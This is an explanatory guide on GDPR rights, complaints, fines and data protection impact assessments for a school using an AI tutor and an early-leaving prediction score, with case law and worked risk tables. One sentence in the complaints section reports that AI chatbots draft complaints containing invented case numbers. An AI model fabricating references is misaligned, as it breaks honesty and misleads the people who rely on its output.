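Article 17(1)(f) gives a special ground for erasing data collected, on the basis of consent, through an online service offered directly to a child. This ground doesn't cover system A if the school uses the tutor under public task, but it does cover a chatbot that a 12-year-old joined at home with a parent's consent. Recital 65 says that the child can still use the right to erasure as an adult. At 19, they could ask the company to delete what they typed at 12, without showing that it had done anything wrong.

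The right to portability, in Article 20, lets people move data they provided to one service to another. It applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and it doesn't cover inferences. In July 2026 the higher regional court in Stuttgart considered a gambler's request for his payment and gaming history. The betting company had sent him a 62-page PDF that reproduced a paper printout, and he couldn't search or copy its text. According to DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026), the court held that the required format depends on whether someone asks for access or portability, and that scanned tables aren't machine-readable.

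| Right | Public task | Legitimate interests | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objection | Yes | Yes | No, but the pupil can withdraw consent |
| Deletion | Yes, unless the task still requires the data | Yes, if the school no longer needs the data or an objection succeeds | Yes, after withdrawal if no other basis applies |
| Portability | No | No | Yes, for data the pupil provided |

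### Deadlines and grounds for refusal

The school must reply to any of these requests without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if a request is complex or the same person has sent several, but it has to explain the delay within the first month. The DPC doesn't accept school holidays as an excuse. Families can ask orally or by email, and the school can't insist on its own form.

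A school can refuse a request if it can't establish who is asking, if an exception to the particular right applies, or if national law restricts the right. It can withhold data if disclosing it would harm other people's rights. If a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, the school can also refuse it or charge a reasonable fee under Article 12(5), but must prove that it is. When a school refuses a request, it must give reasons and tell the person that they have the right to complain and to go to court.

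The Court of Justice held in January 2025 that a supervisory authority can't reject complaints as excessive just because one person has sent many of them. It must show that the person intends to abuse the right to complain. In *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), a German court asked whether even a first access request could be excessive. Taylor Wessing's *Refusal to provide information upon initial request for access* (2025) explains that the Advocate General wanted specific evidence of abusive intent, such as the timing of the request, and not just public reports about the person's habits. Digital Policy Alert's *Advocate General issued opinion in case concerning access rights* lists a further step in March 2026, so a school should look up the outcome before refusing anyone on this ground.

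### One request about system B

This example assumes that national law clearly allows system B. On Friday 18 December 2026, the last day of term, Ms Berg emails a form tutor. She has heard that a computer marked her daughter Sofie, aged 13, as likely to leave school. She wants to see everything behind this and wants it to stop, because Sofie is often in hospital and the program counts this against her. Her email doesn't mention the GDPR, but it is both an access request and an objection.

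The tutor forwards Ms Berg's request the same day to the staff member responsible for data protection. The reply is due by Monday 18 January. The January scores would normally replace the old ones, so the school first blocks deletion of Sofie's autumn score. It also stops using that score. Ms Berg wrote from the address in the school's records, so the school doesn't ask for a copy of her passport. Sofie confirms by phone that she agrees with the request.

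After the holidays, the office collects the inputs, the score, the access log and the tutor's note, and blacks out a classmate's name in the note. It finds that staff had recorded a hospital stay as unexcused. The school corrects the absences and recalculates the score, which no longer produces a flag. It also accepts the objection. On 14 January it writes:

> Dear Sofie and Ms Berg,
>
> Our program marked Sofie because we had recorded 14 days of unexcused absence, but she was in hospital for eight of them. We are sorry for this mistake and have corrected it. With six days, the program does not mark her. We have deleted both results and will not score Sofie again. Her form tutor will keep in touch with her as before. The attached pages show the data we used, the old result, who received the data and when staff looked at it. They also explain your rights. If you disagree, you can complain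 to the data protection authority or go to court.

The attachment gives the family a copy of the old score in case they want to complain. The school keeps the correspondence for a limited time to show how it handled the request. It also checks whether other pupils' hospital days were recorded wrongly.

### Complaints, orders and compensation

A family can complain to the supervisory authority for free, even without contacting the school first. If they hear nothing within three months, they can take the authority to court. They can also sue the school directly, or have a non-profit organisation such as noyb represent them.

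The data protection authority in the German state of Lower Saxony received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before. DataAgenda attributes the rise partly to AI chatbots, which supply ready-made complaints, sometimes with invented case numbers. Schools can expect similar letters. An invented case number doesn't make a request invalid, so the school should ignore the number and answer the request.

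The authority can order the school to answer a request or to correct or delete data, but it doesn't have to punish every infringement. In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), a savings bank had disciplined an employee for looking at a customer's data without permission. The Court held that an authority may decide against corrective measures if the controller has already put things right and such measures are no longer necessary. A school that finds and fixes its own mistake is therefore in a better position when a complaint arrives.

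Only a court can award compensation under Article 82. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings. One man was offended by the party it assigned to him and claimed €1,000, although the company hadn't passed the inference on. The Court of Justice held that compensation requires an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

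A pupil whose wrong score stayed in a closed system would probably struggle to prove damage. If a teacher accidentally emailed the scores to the whole class and a pupil was teased for weeks, the pupil could cite the teasing as damage. In a 2024 Latvian case, the Court accepted that an apology can be adequate compensation if it fully makes up for the damage. If the school and the supplier are both responsible, the family can claim the whole amount from either, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other.

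The Advocate General in *Brillen Rottler* also favoured a broad reading of Article 82, which refers to damage from an "infringement" in one paragraph and from "processing" in others. This reading could help a family whose request a school ignored, because failing to reply is an infringement but arguably not processing.

### Why many state schools can't be fined

Under Article 83(7), each member state decides whether, and how far, authorities may fine public bodies. Germany and Austria generally exempt them. Sweden and Poland allow fines but cap them well below the GDPR's maximum. Italy fines its state schools. *2.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Istituto Omnicomprensivo Ancel Keys di Castelnuovo Cilento* (Holzhofer, 2026) records a €2,000 fine on a school that told a mayor about a pupil's vaccination status. Holzhofer also lists a €4,000 fine on a school whose poor anonymisation exposed a pupil's health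 data.

These sums are small for the sector. The law firm CMS counts 327 fines in the public and education sector, averaging €113,302. One fine of €5 million, against the French employment agency France Travail after a data breach, makes up more than an eighth of the total value.

The usual argument for exempting public bodies from fines is that a fine only moves public money around and may leave a school with less to spend on pupils. Critics answer that it is unfair to treat public bodies more leniently than companies. According to *Arrest Nr. C.24.0186.N* (2025), a ruling by the Hof van Cassatie, Belgium's highest civil court, Belgian lawmakers responded to this complaint by allowing fines on public-law bodies that offer goods or services on a market. They had transport, post and telephone companies in mind.

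A Belgian case now before the Court of Justice concerns who counts as a public body. Rijo (2026), in *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view*, traces it to July 2019, when a father complained about an online survey of pupils' wellbeing. The school had not told parents about the survey beforehand. It belonged to a private non-profit association that runs state-subsidised schools in the Zuid-Kempen area.

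In June 2020 the Belgian authority fined the association €2,000 after finding that it had no valid lawful basis, had breached the rules on children's consent, had collected too much data and had informed people poorly. A Brussels court found the reasoning on the exemption for public bodies inadequate, and in March 2021 the authority imposed a new fine of €1,000. It argued that a subsidised private school is a public authority under Belgian law but not under Article 83(7), so Belgium could not exempt it. The Brussels court annulled the new fine, then annulled it again after a successful appeal. In 2025 the highest court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

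On 10 September 2026, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona sided with the authority in this case, C-458/25. He concluded that Belgian law can't exempt a privately run association from fines just because its schools receive public money. His opinion doesn't bind the Court, which had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

If the judges agree, a subsidised private school in Belgium could be fined for a survey that a municipal school could run without being fined. That difference is hard to justify to the pupils. But Article 83(7) concerns only fines, so the authority could still order the municipal school to delete the answers, and its pupils could still sue for compensation.

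## Assessing the risks and approving or refusing the system

The Belgian school association ran its survey before the legal questions about it were settled, and the dispute has lasted seven years. For riskier uses of personal data, Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to identify problems in a written impact assessment before the use begins. The example school includes its earlier decisions about systems A and B in this assessment, and the head uses it to approve or refuse each system.

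### When Article 35 requires an assessment

A controller must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35(3) gives three examples: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of special-category data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. Each national authority also publishes a list of processing that needs an assessment, and a school should check that list first.

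For cases that neither list settles, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) set out nine criteria. Processing that meets two of them usually needs an assessment, and sometimes meeting one is enough. The table assumes that system A, the chatbot tutor, adapts its exercises to each pupil, and that system B, the early-leaving score, uses only marks and unexcused absences.

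| Criterion | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | No, if a teacher decides on marks | No, if tutors really review the scores |
| Systematic monitoring | Arguably, since it logs every conversation | Arguably, since it tracks every pupil each term |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, because of what pupils type | Probably not, without the support records |
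| Large scale | Doubtful for one school | Doubtful for one school |
| Matching or combining datasets | No, unless the school links it to other records | Yes |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, children | Yes, children |
| Innovative technology | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing people from using a right or service | No | Only if a score decides who gets help |

Each system clearly meets four criteria, so the school needs to assess both. Promising good safeguards doesn't remove this duty, because under the guidelines the criteria apply regardless of the measures a controller plans.

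Processing that meets two criteria doesn't always require an assessment. Under the guidelines, a doctor working alone doesn't need one, despite holding sensitive data about vulnerable patients. The same might be true of a teacher's own list of marks and exam arrangements. A school that decides against an assessment should record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer.

Article 35(10) lifts the duty to carry out an impact assessment for processing that a specific law regulates, if lawmakers assessed the impact when they drafted that law. A ministry that legislates for early-leaving scores may have done this. But it can't have known which product the school would buy, so the school would probably still need to assess the details of that product.

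Skipping a required assessment, or doing it badly, can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is more. This is the lower of the GDPR's two bands of fines.

### Starting before the purchase

Under the guidelines, controllers should start the assessment as early as practicable, even if they don't yet know every detail. For a school, that means before it signs a contract. The supplier's legal duty to help with the assessment comes from the Article 28 contract, so before signing, the school's main leverage is that it hasn't yet committed to buy. It can include its questions in the call for tenders and use the answers to complete the assessment.

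A supplier may offer its own assessment, which is useful for describing the software, but the school remains responsible for assessing how it will use the product. Each school that shares an assessment with others, as the Danish authority encourages, must still put the agreed measures in place and check how its own pupils differ, for instance if it has a unit for children with autism.

### What the assessment must contain

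Article 35(7) requires four things, and the school has already done much of the work for them:

1. A systematic description of the processing and its purposes. This takes in the roles of the school and the supplier, the data fields, the recipients and the retention periods. It has to cover every layer of the technology, which Helsingør's assessment of Google's tools had failed to do.
2. An assessment of necessity and proportionality. This includes the lawful basis, any Article 9 exception, and evidence that a simpler method would do the job less well.
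3. An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms. The risks that count here are the pupils', such as a teacher giving up on a child. Bad publicity is the school's own problem and belongs elsewhere.
4. The measures that will reduce those risks and show that the school complies.

The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) turns these requirements into a form. The board adopted it on 10 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 June. The EDPB says that once the template is final, national authorities will either adopt it or make their own templates compatible with it. No final version had appeared by early December. *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, describes use of the template as voluntary for now but possibly mandatory later.

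The EDPB template has separate tables for threats from the processing as planned and for threats from malfunctions, attacks and other abnormal events, which is especially useful for AI. An assessment written mainly by IT staff can easily miss the first group. That group includes system B's wrong flags, about 138 in each run, which occur when the software performs exactly as the supplier promised.

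The template also includes a warning that a risk with very severe consequences may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. Many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiply the two, which can hide such a risk because a rare disaster (1 × 4) gets the same score as a constant nuisance (4 × 1). For example, a leaked address that could lead a violent parent to a child could score the same as a slow login page.

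### The data protection officer, pupils and parents

A state school generally has to appoint a data protection officer, whom it can share with other schools. Article 35(2) requires the school to ask for the officer's advice on the assessment. The officer advises and monitors, but the head or another person acting for the controller decides. If the head overrules the officer, the file should contain the advice and the head's reasons.

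Under Article 35(9), the controller must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". Doing so seems clearly appropriate for a system that scores every child in a school. The guidelines mention studies and surveys as possible methods, and note that asking for consent does not count as seeking views.

The example school could consult the pupils' council, the parents' council and a few form groups about system B. It should show them a sample score and ask what they would do differently if they knew about it. Some pupils might come to school ill to protect their score, a risk that staff could easily miss. The school doesn't need to ask anyone about their own health or family. If it goes ahead against the families' views, it has to document why.

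The GDPR doesn't require schools to publish an assessment, but the guidelines recommend publishing at least a summary, particularly where a public authority's plans affect the public. A page on the school's website that leaves out the security details would be enough.

### Asking the authority when high risk remains

If the school can't bring a high risk down to an acceptable level but still wants to proceed, Article 36 requires it to consult the supervisory authority before starting. The guidelines describe the remaining risk as unacceptable when people could suffer significant or irreversible consequences that they may not overcome, or when it seems obvious that the harm will occur. National law may also require consultation or prior authorisation for certain public tasks, whatever the remaining risk.

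The school sends the authority the full assessment, the purposes of the processing, the planned safeguards and a description of who is responsible for what. If the authority thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can take six more weeks in a complex case, but must tell the school about the extension within one month of receiving the request. The authority can pause these periods while it waits for information.

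If the school submits system B on 1 March 2027, the authority's advice is due by 26 April, or by 7 June if the authority extends the period. Both dates assume that it doesn't suspend the period. A school that wants to start using the system in September therefore can't wait until the end of the summer term to submit it. It also can't treat silence as approval, because under recital 94 the authority can still intervene after the deadline.

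Consultation doesn't replace a legal basis. If no law allows the school to use certain data, it should drop those data or refuse the system rather than knowingly send the authority an unlawful plan.

### Two versions of system B

Suppose the supplier's standard package imports complete pupil files and emails parents about every flag. It also keeps each flag until the pupil leaves and lets the supplier train its next model on the records.

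The school rates likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. High likelihood means the school expects the problem in almost every run. High severity means lasting damage to a pupil's education, health or safety, and medium severity means the problem affects how the school treats the pupil for weeks.

| Risk in the standard package | Likelihood | Severity | Measure offered | Remaining risk | Decision |
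|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses health data without an Article 9 exception | High | High | Codes in place of names | High | Refuse |
| Parents get a warning about a child who was never likely to leave | High | Medium | A line in the email about possible errors | High | Refuse |
| An old flag affects how new teachers treat a pupil | High | High | None | High | Refuse |
| The supplier trains its own model on the records | High | Medium | Families can opt out | High | Refuse |
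| An outsider obtains complete pupil files | Low | High | Encryption | Medium | Send less data |

The first row would be enough to refuse this version, since codes don't supply the missing exception.

The changed version uses coded marks and unexcused absences, bans training, and sends each score only to the pupil's form tutor.

| Risk in the changed version | Likelihood | Severity | Measure | Remaining risk | Decision |
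|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong flag lowers a tutor's expectations of a pupil | High | Medium | The tutor checks the records and talks to the pupil; the score expires after a term | Medium | Accept, with a review after two terms |
| Tutors confirm flags without looking | Medium | Medium | Time for reviews in the timetable; tutors list their own concerns first | Low | Accept |
| Tutors overlook pupils whom the model misses | Medium | High | A termly look at unflagged pupils; no score needed for mentoring | Medium | Accept, with a check on who gets help |
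| The model wrongly flags disabled pupils more often | Medium | High | Test results by group before the start; a yearly check | Medium | Accept only if the results are good |
| Staff use scores for discipline or course placement | Medium | High | A written ban; a log of who opened each score and why | Low | Accept |
| Someone at the supplier recognises a pupil | Low | Medium | Few fields; deletion after scoring | Low | Accept |

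These ratings are judgements, and a reviewer who had seen teachers give up on pupils because of weak evidence could reasonably rate the first remaining risk as high. The school would then have to find a better measure, consult the authority or drop the plan.

The EDPB template offers four outcomes: reject, consult, approve, or approve on conditions. The changed version qualifies for approval on conditions. Before the first run, the school must identify a national provision that clearly covers such predictions, obtain satisfactory test results from the supplier, and schedule the review hours in tutors' timetables. If it can't identify such a provision, it must refuse this version too, however low the risks look.

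The review after two terms should test whether system B is necessary. The school can count the pupils who turned out to need help and were flagged by the model but not listed by their tutors. If there are only two or three, the school will struggle to justify scoring the other 997 or so.

### How assessments fail

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, with chapters on documentation pitfalls and on children. Under this voluntary supervision, companies show the Commission a product before launch, and it tries to influence the design. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, puts the number of products and services at around 180.

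The Data Protection Commission's *DPC AI Insights Report* states that most of these contacts led to recommendations, and it also mentions improvements in the protection of children. The companies were mainly large technology firms, so the findings don't apply directly to schools. But a school's supplier may well build on one of their models, and the school can ask whether the Commission made recommendations about that model.

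Transparency was the most striking weakness. Woollacott reports that it came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions. The authority criticised notices that are hard to find, that don't address users, or that concern features people never use. It also insisted that explaining the processing afterwards doesn't make up for failing to explain it beforehand. An assessment that lists "privacy notice" as a measure should therefore include the text of the notice and the date pupils will get it.

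An organisation can also fail by underrating its own risks. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35. Low ratings prove little unless each has a reason that an outsider could check.

The UK's ICO describes an employer that assessed a recruitment tool and rated the overall remaining risk "very high". The employer took no measures to reduce the risks it had found and didn't consult the regulator.

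Assessments can also be too general about children. In 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap hadn't adequately assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot to users, including those aged 13 to 17. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says Snap submitted a fifth version of its assessment that November, followed by written arguments, a hearing and more questions into February 2024. The ICO accepted that version. The case arose under UK law, but the chatbot resembles system A, and some of the earlier shortcomings concerned the warning against sharing sensitive information. The example school plans a similar notice. Some 11-year-olds will ignore it, so the school's assessment should explain what happens when they do.

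### The AI Act's separate assessment

Annex III of the AI Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education:

- deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer someone's learning;
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access;
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

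System A probably falls under the second use if it marks answers and uses the marks to pick exercises. System B is less clear, because the list doesn't include predictions of early leaving. The third use would cover it if the school used its scores to move pupils to another programme. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people.

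The tutor may therefore be high-risk under the AI Act while the score is not, even though most parents would find the score more worrying. A supplier's declaration that its product is "not high-risk" covers only Annex III of the AI Act, so the school still has to apply the nine GDPR criteria.

Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most Annex III systems. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify the market surveillance authority of the result. If a GDPR impact assessment already meets some of these requirements, the new assessment builds on it.

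The AI Act amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Older guides, such as Forvis Mazars' *Data protection newsletter*, still give August 2026. The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR, so a school that buys system A now still needs to complete its Article 35 assessment before pupils log in.

Doing both assessments together would save work later. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines them in one 64-page document with a heading for children's data. That is a lot for one head teacher to complete, so it would be better for an education authority to do it once for all its schools. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has also released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right affected, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free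 tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

### Checking the file against the 2026 resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in education in November 2026. To prepare for it, the Assembly's working group surveyed data protection authorities, and the Assembly's *Digital Education Working Group Report* (2025) describes that survey. The resolution's eleven principles, as listed by the CNIL, can be used to check quickly whether the file for system B is complete.

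| Principle | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Best interests of the child | Too little so far |
| Roles and responsibilities | School as controller, supplier as processor |
| Legal basis and strict purpose limits | The national provision, once confirmed; one stated purpose |
| Privacy impact or risk assessments | The table of risks and the decision |
| Privacy by design and default | Few fields, codes, restricted access |
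| Accuracy and retention limits | Checks on absences; scores that expire |
| Automated decision-making | A tutor's judgement on every flag |
| Information security | A separate code list; access logs |
| Transparency and accountability | Notices before the first score; a public summary |
| Processing agreements and procurement | The Article 28 contract with its training ban |
| Rights of children, guardians and education professionals | Procedures for families, but nothing for staff |

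The first principle makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, but a school can list every risk in its assessment without explaining how a flagged pupil would benefit. The school should name the help it will offer, such as a mentor or a changed timetable, because it has no good reason to predict who needs help if it can't provide any.

The other gap concerns the data the school will collect about tutors. To detect whether tutors are approving the model's output without checking it, the school will record how often each tutor's decisions match that output. These records are personal data about the tutor. The school needs to tell tutors about them in advance, and it shouldn't reuse the figures in appraisals without tutors' knowledge.

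The authorities also committed to stressing that AI in education needs a legal framework, which would help schools that have no national provision to rely on for a system like B.

### When to review the decision

Article 35(11) requires the controller to check whether the processing still matches the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. The school should write down in advance what will trigger a review and who will do it.

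A new model version is the most likely trigger. The contract should require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version running for a while, so that the supplier can run both on the same coded records. If 60 pupils move on or off the list, the school needs an explanation before it switches.

A new purpose needs a review even if the software stays the same. Kadlecová explains in *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively* that GDPR obligations depend on the purpose, context and risk of a use, not on the tool. If the deputy head wants to use the scores to decide who may go on an exchange trip, the existing approval doesn't cover that use.

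Error rates can change even if the software stays the same. At the supplier's stated rates, system B should flag about 198 pupils in a run. If pupils' results don't depend on one another, the standard deviation is √(80 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 920 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 11.5, so roughly 95% of runs should produce between 175 and 221 flags. A run with 260 flags more likely has a cause other than chance, perhaps that staff have started to record late arrivals as absences. A normal total doesn't prove that the model is flagging the right pupils, so the school should also compare the flags each year with who left.

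The school needs to review the system straight away after a data breach, a ruling against the supplier, or a complaint that reveals a wider fault, such as hospital days recorded as truancy. It should stop using the scores while it finds out how many pupils the fault affects.

Some changes build up too slowly to trigger anything, such as tutors spending a little less time on each flag every term. The approval should therefore expire after a year, and system B should stop running unless the head signs a new one.
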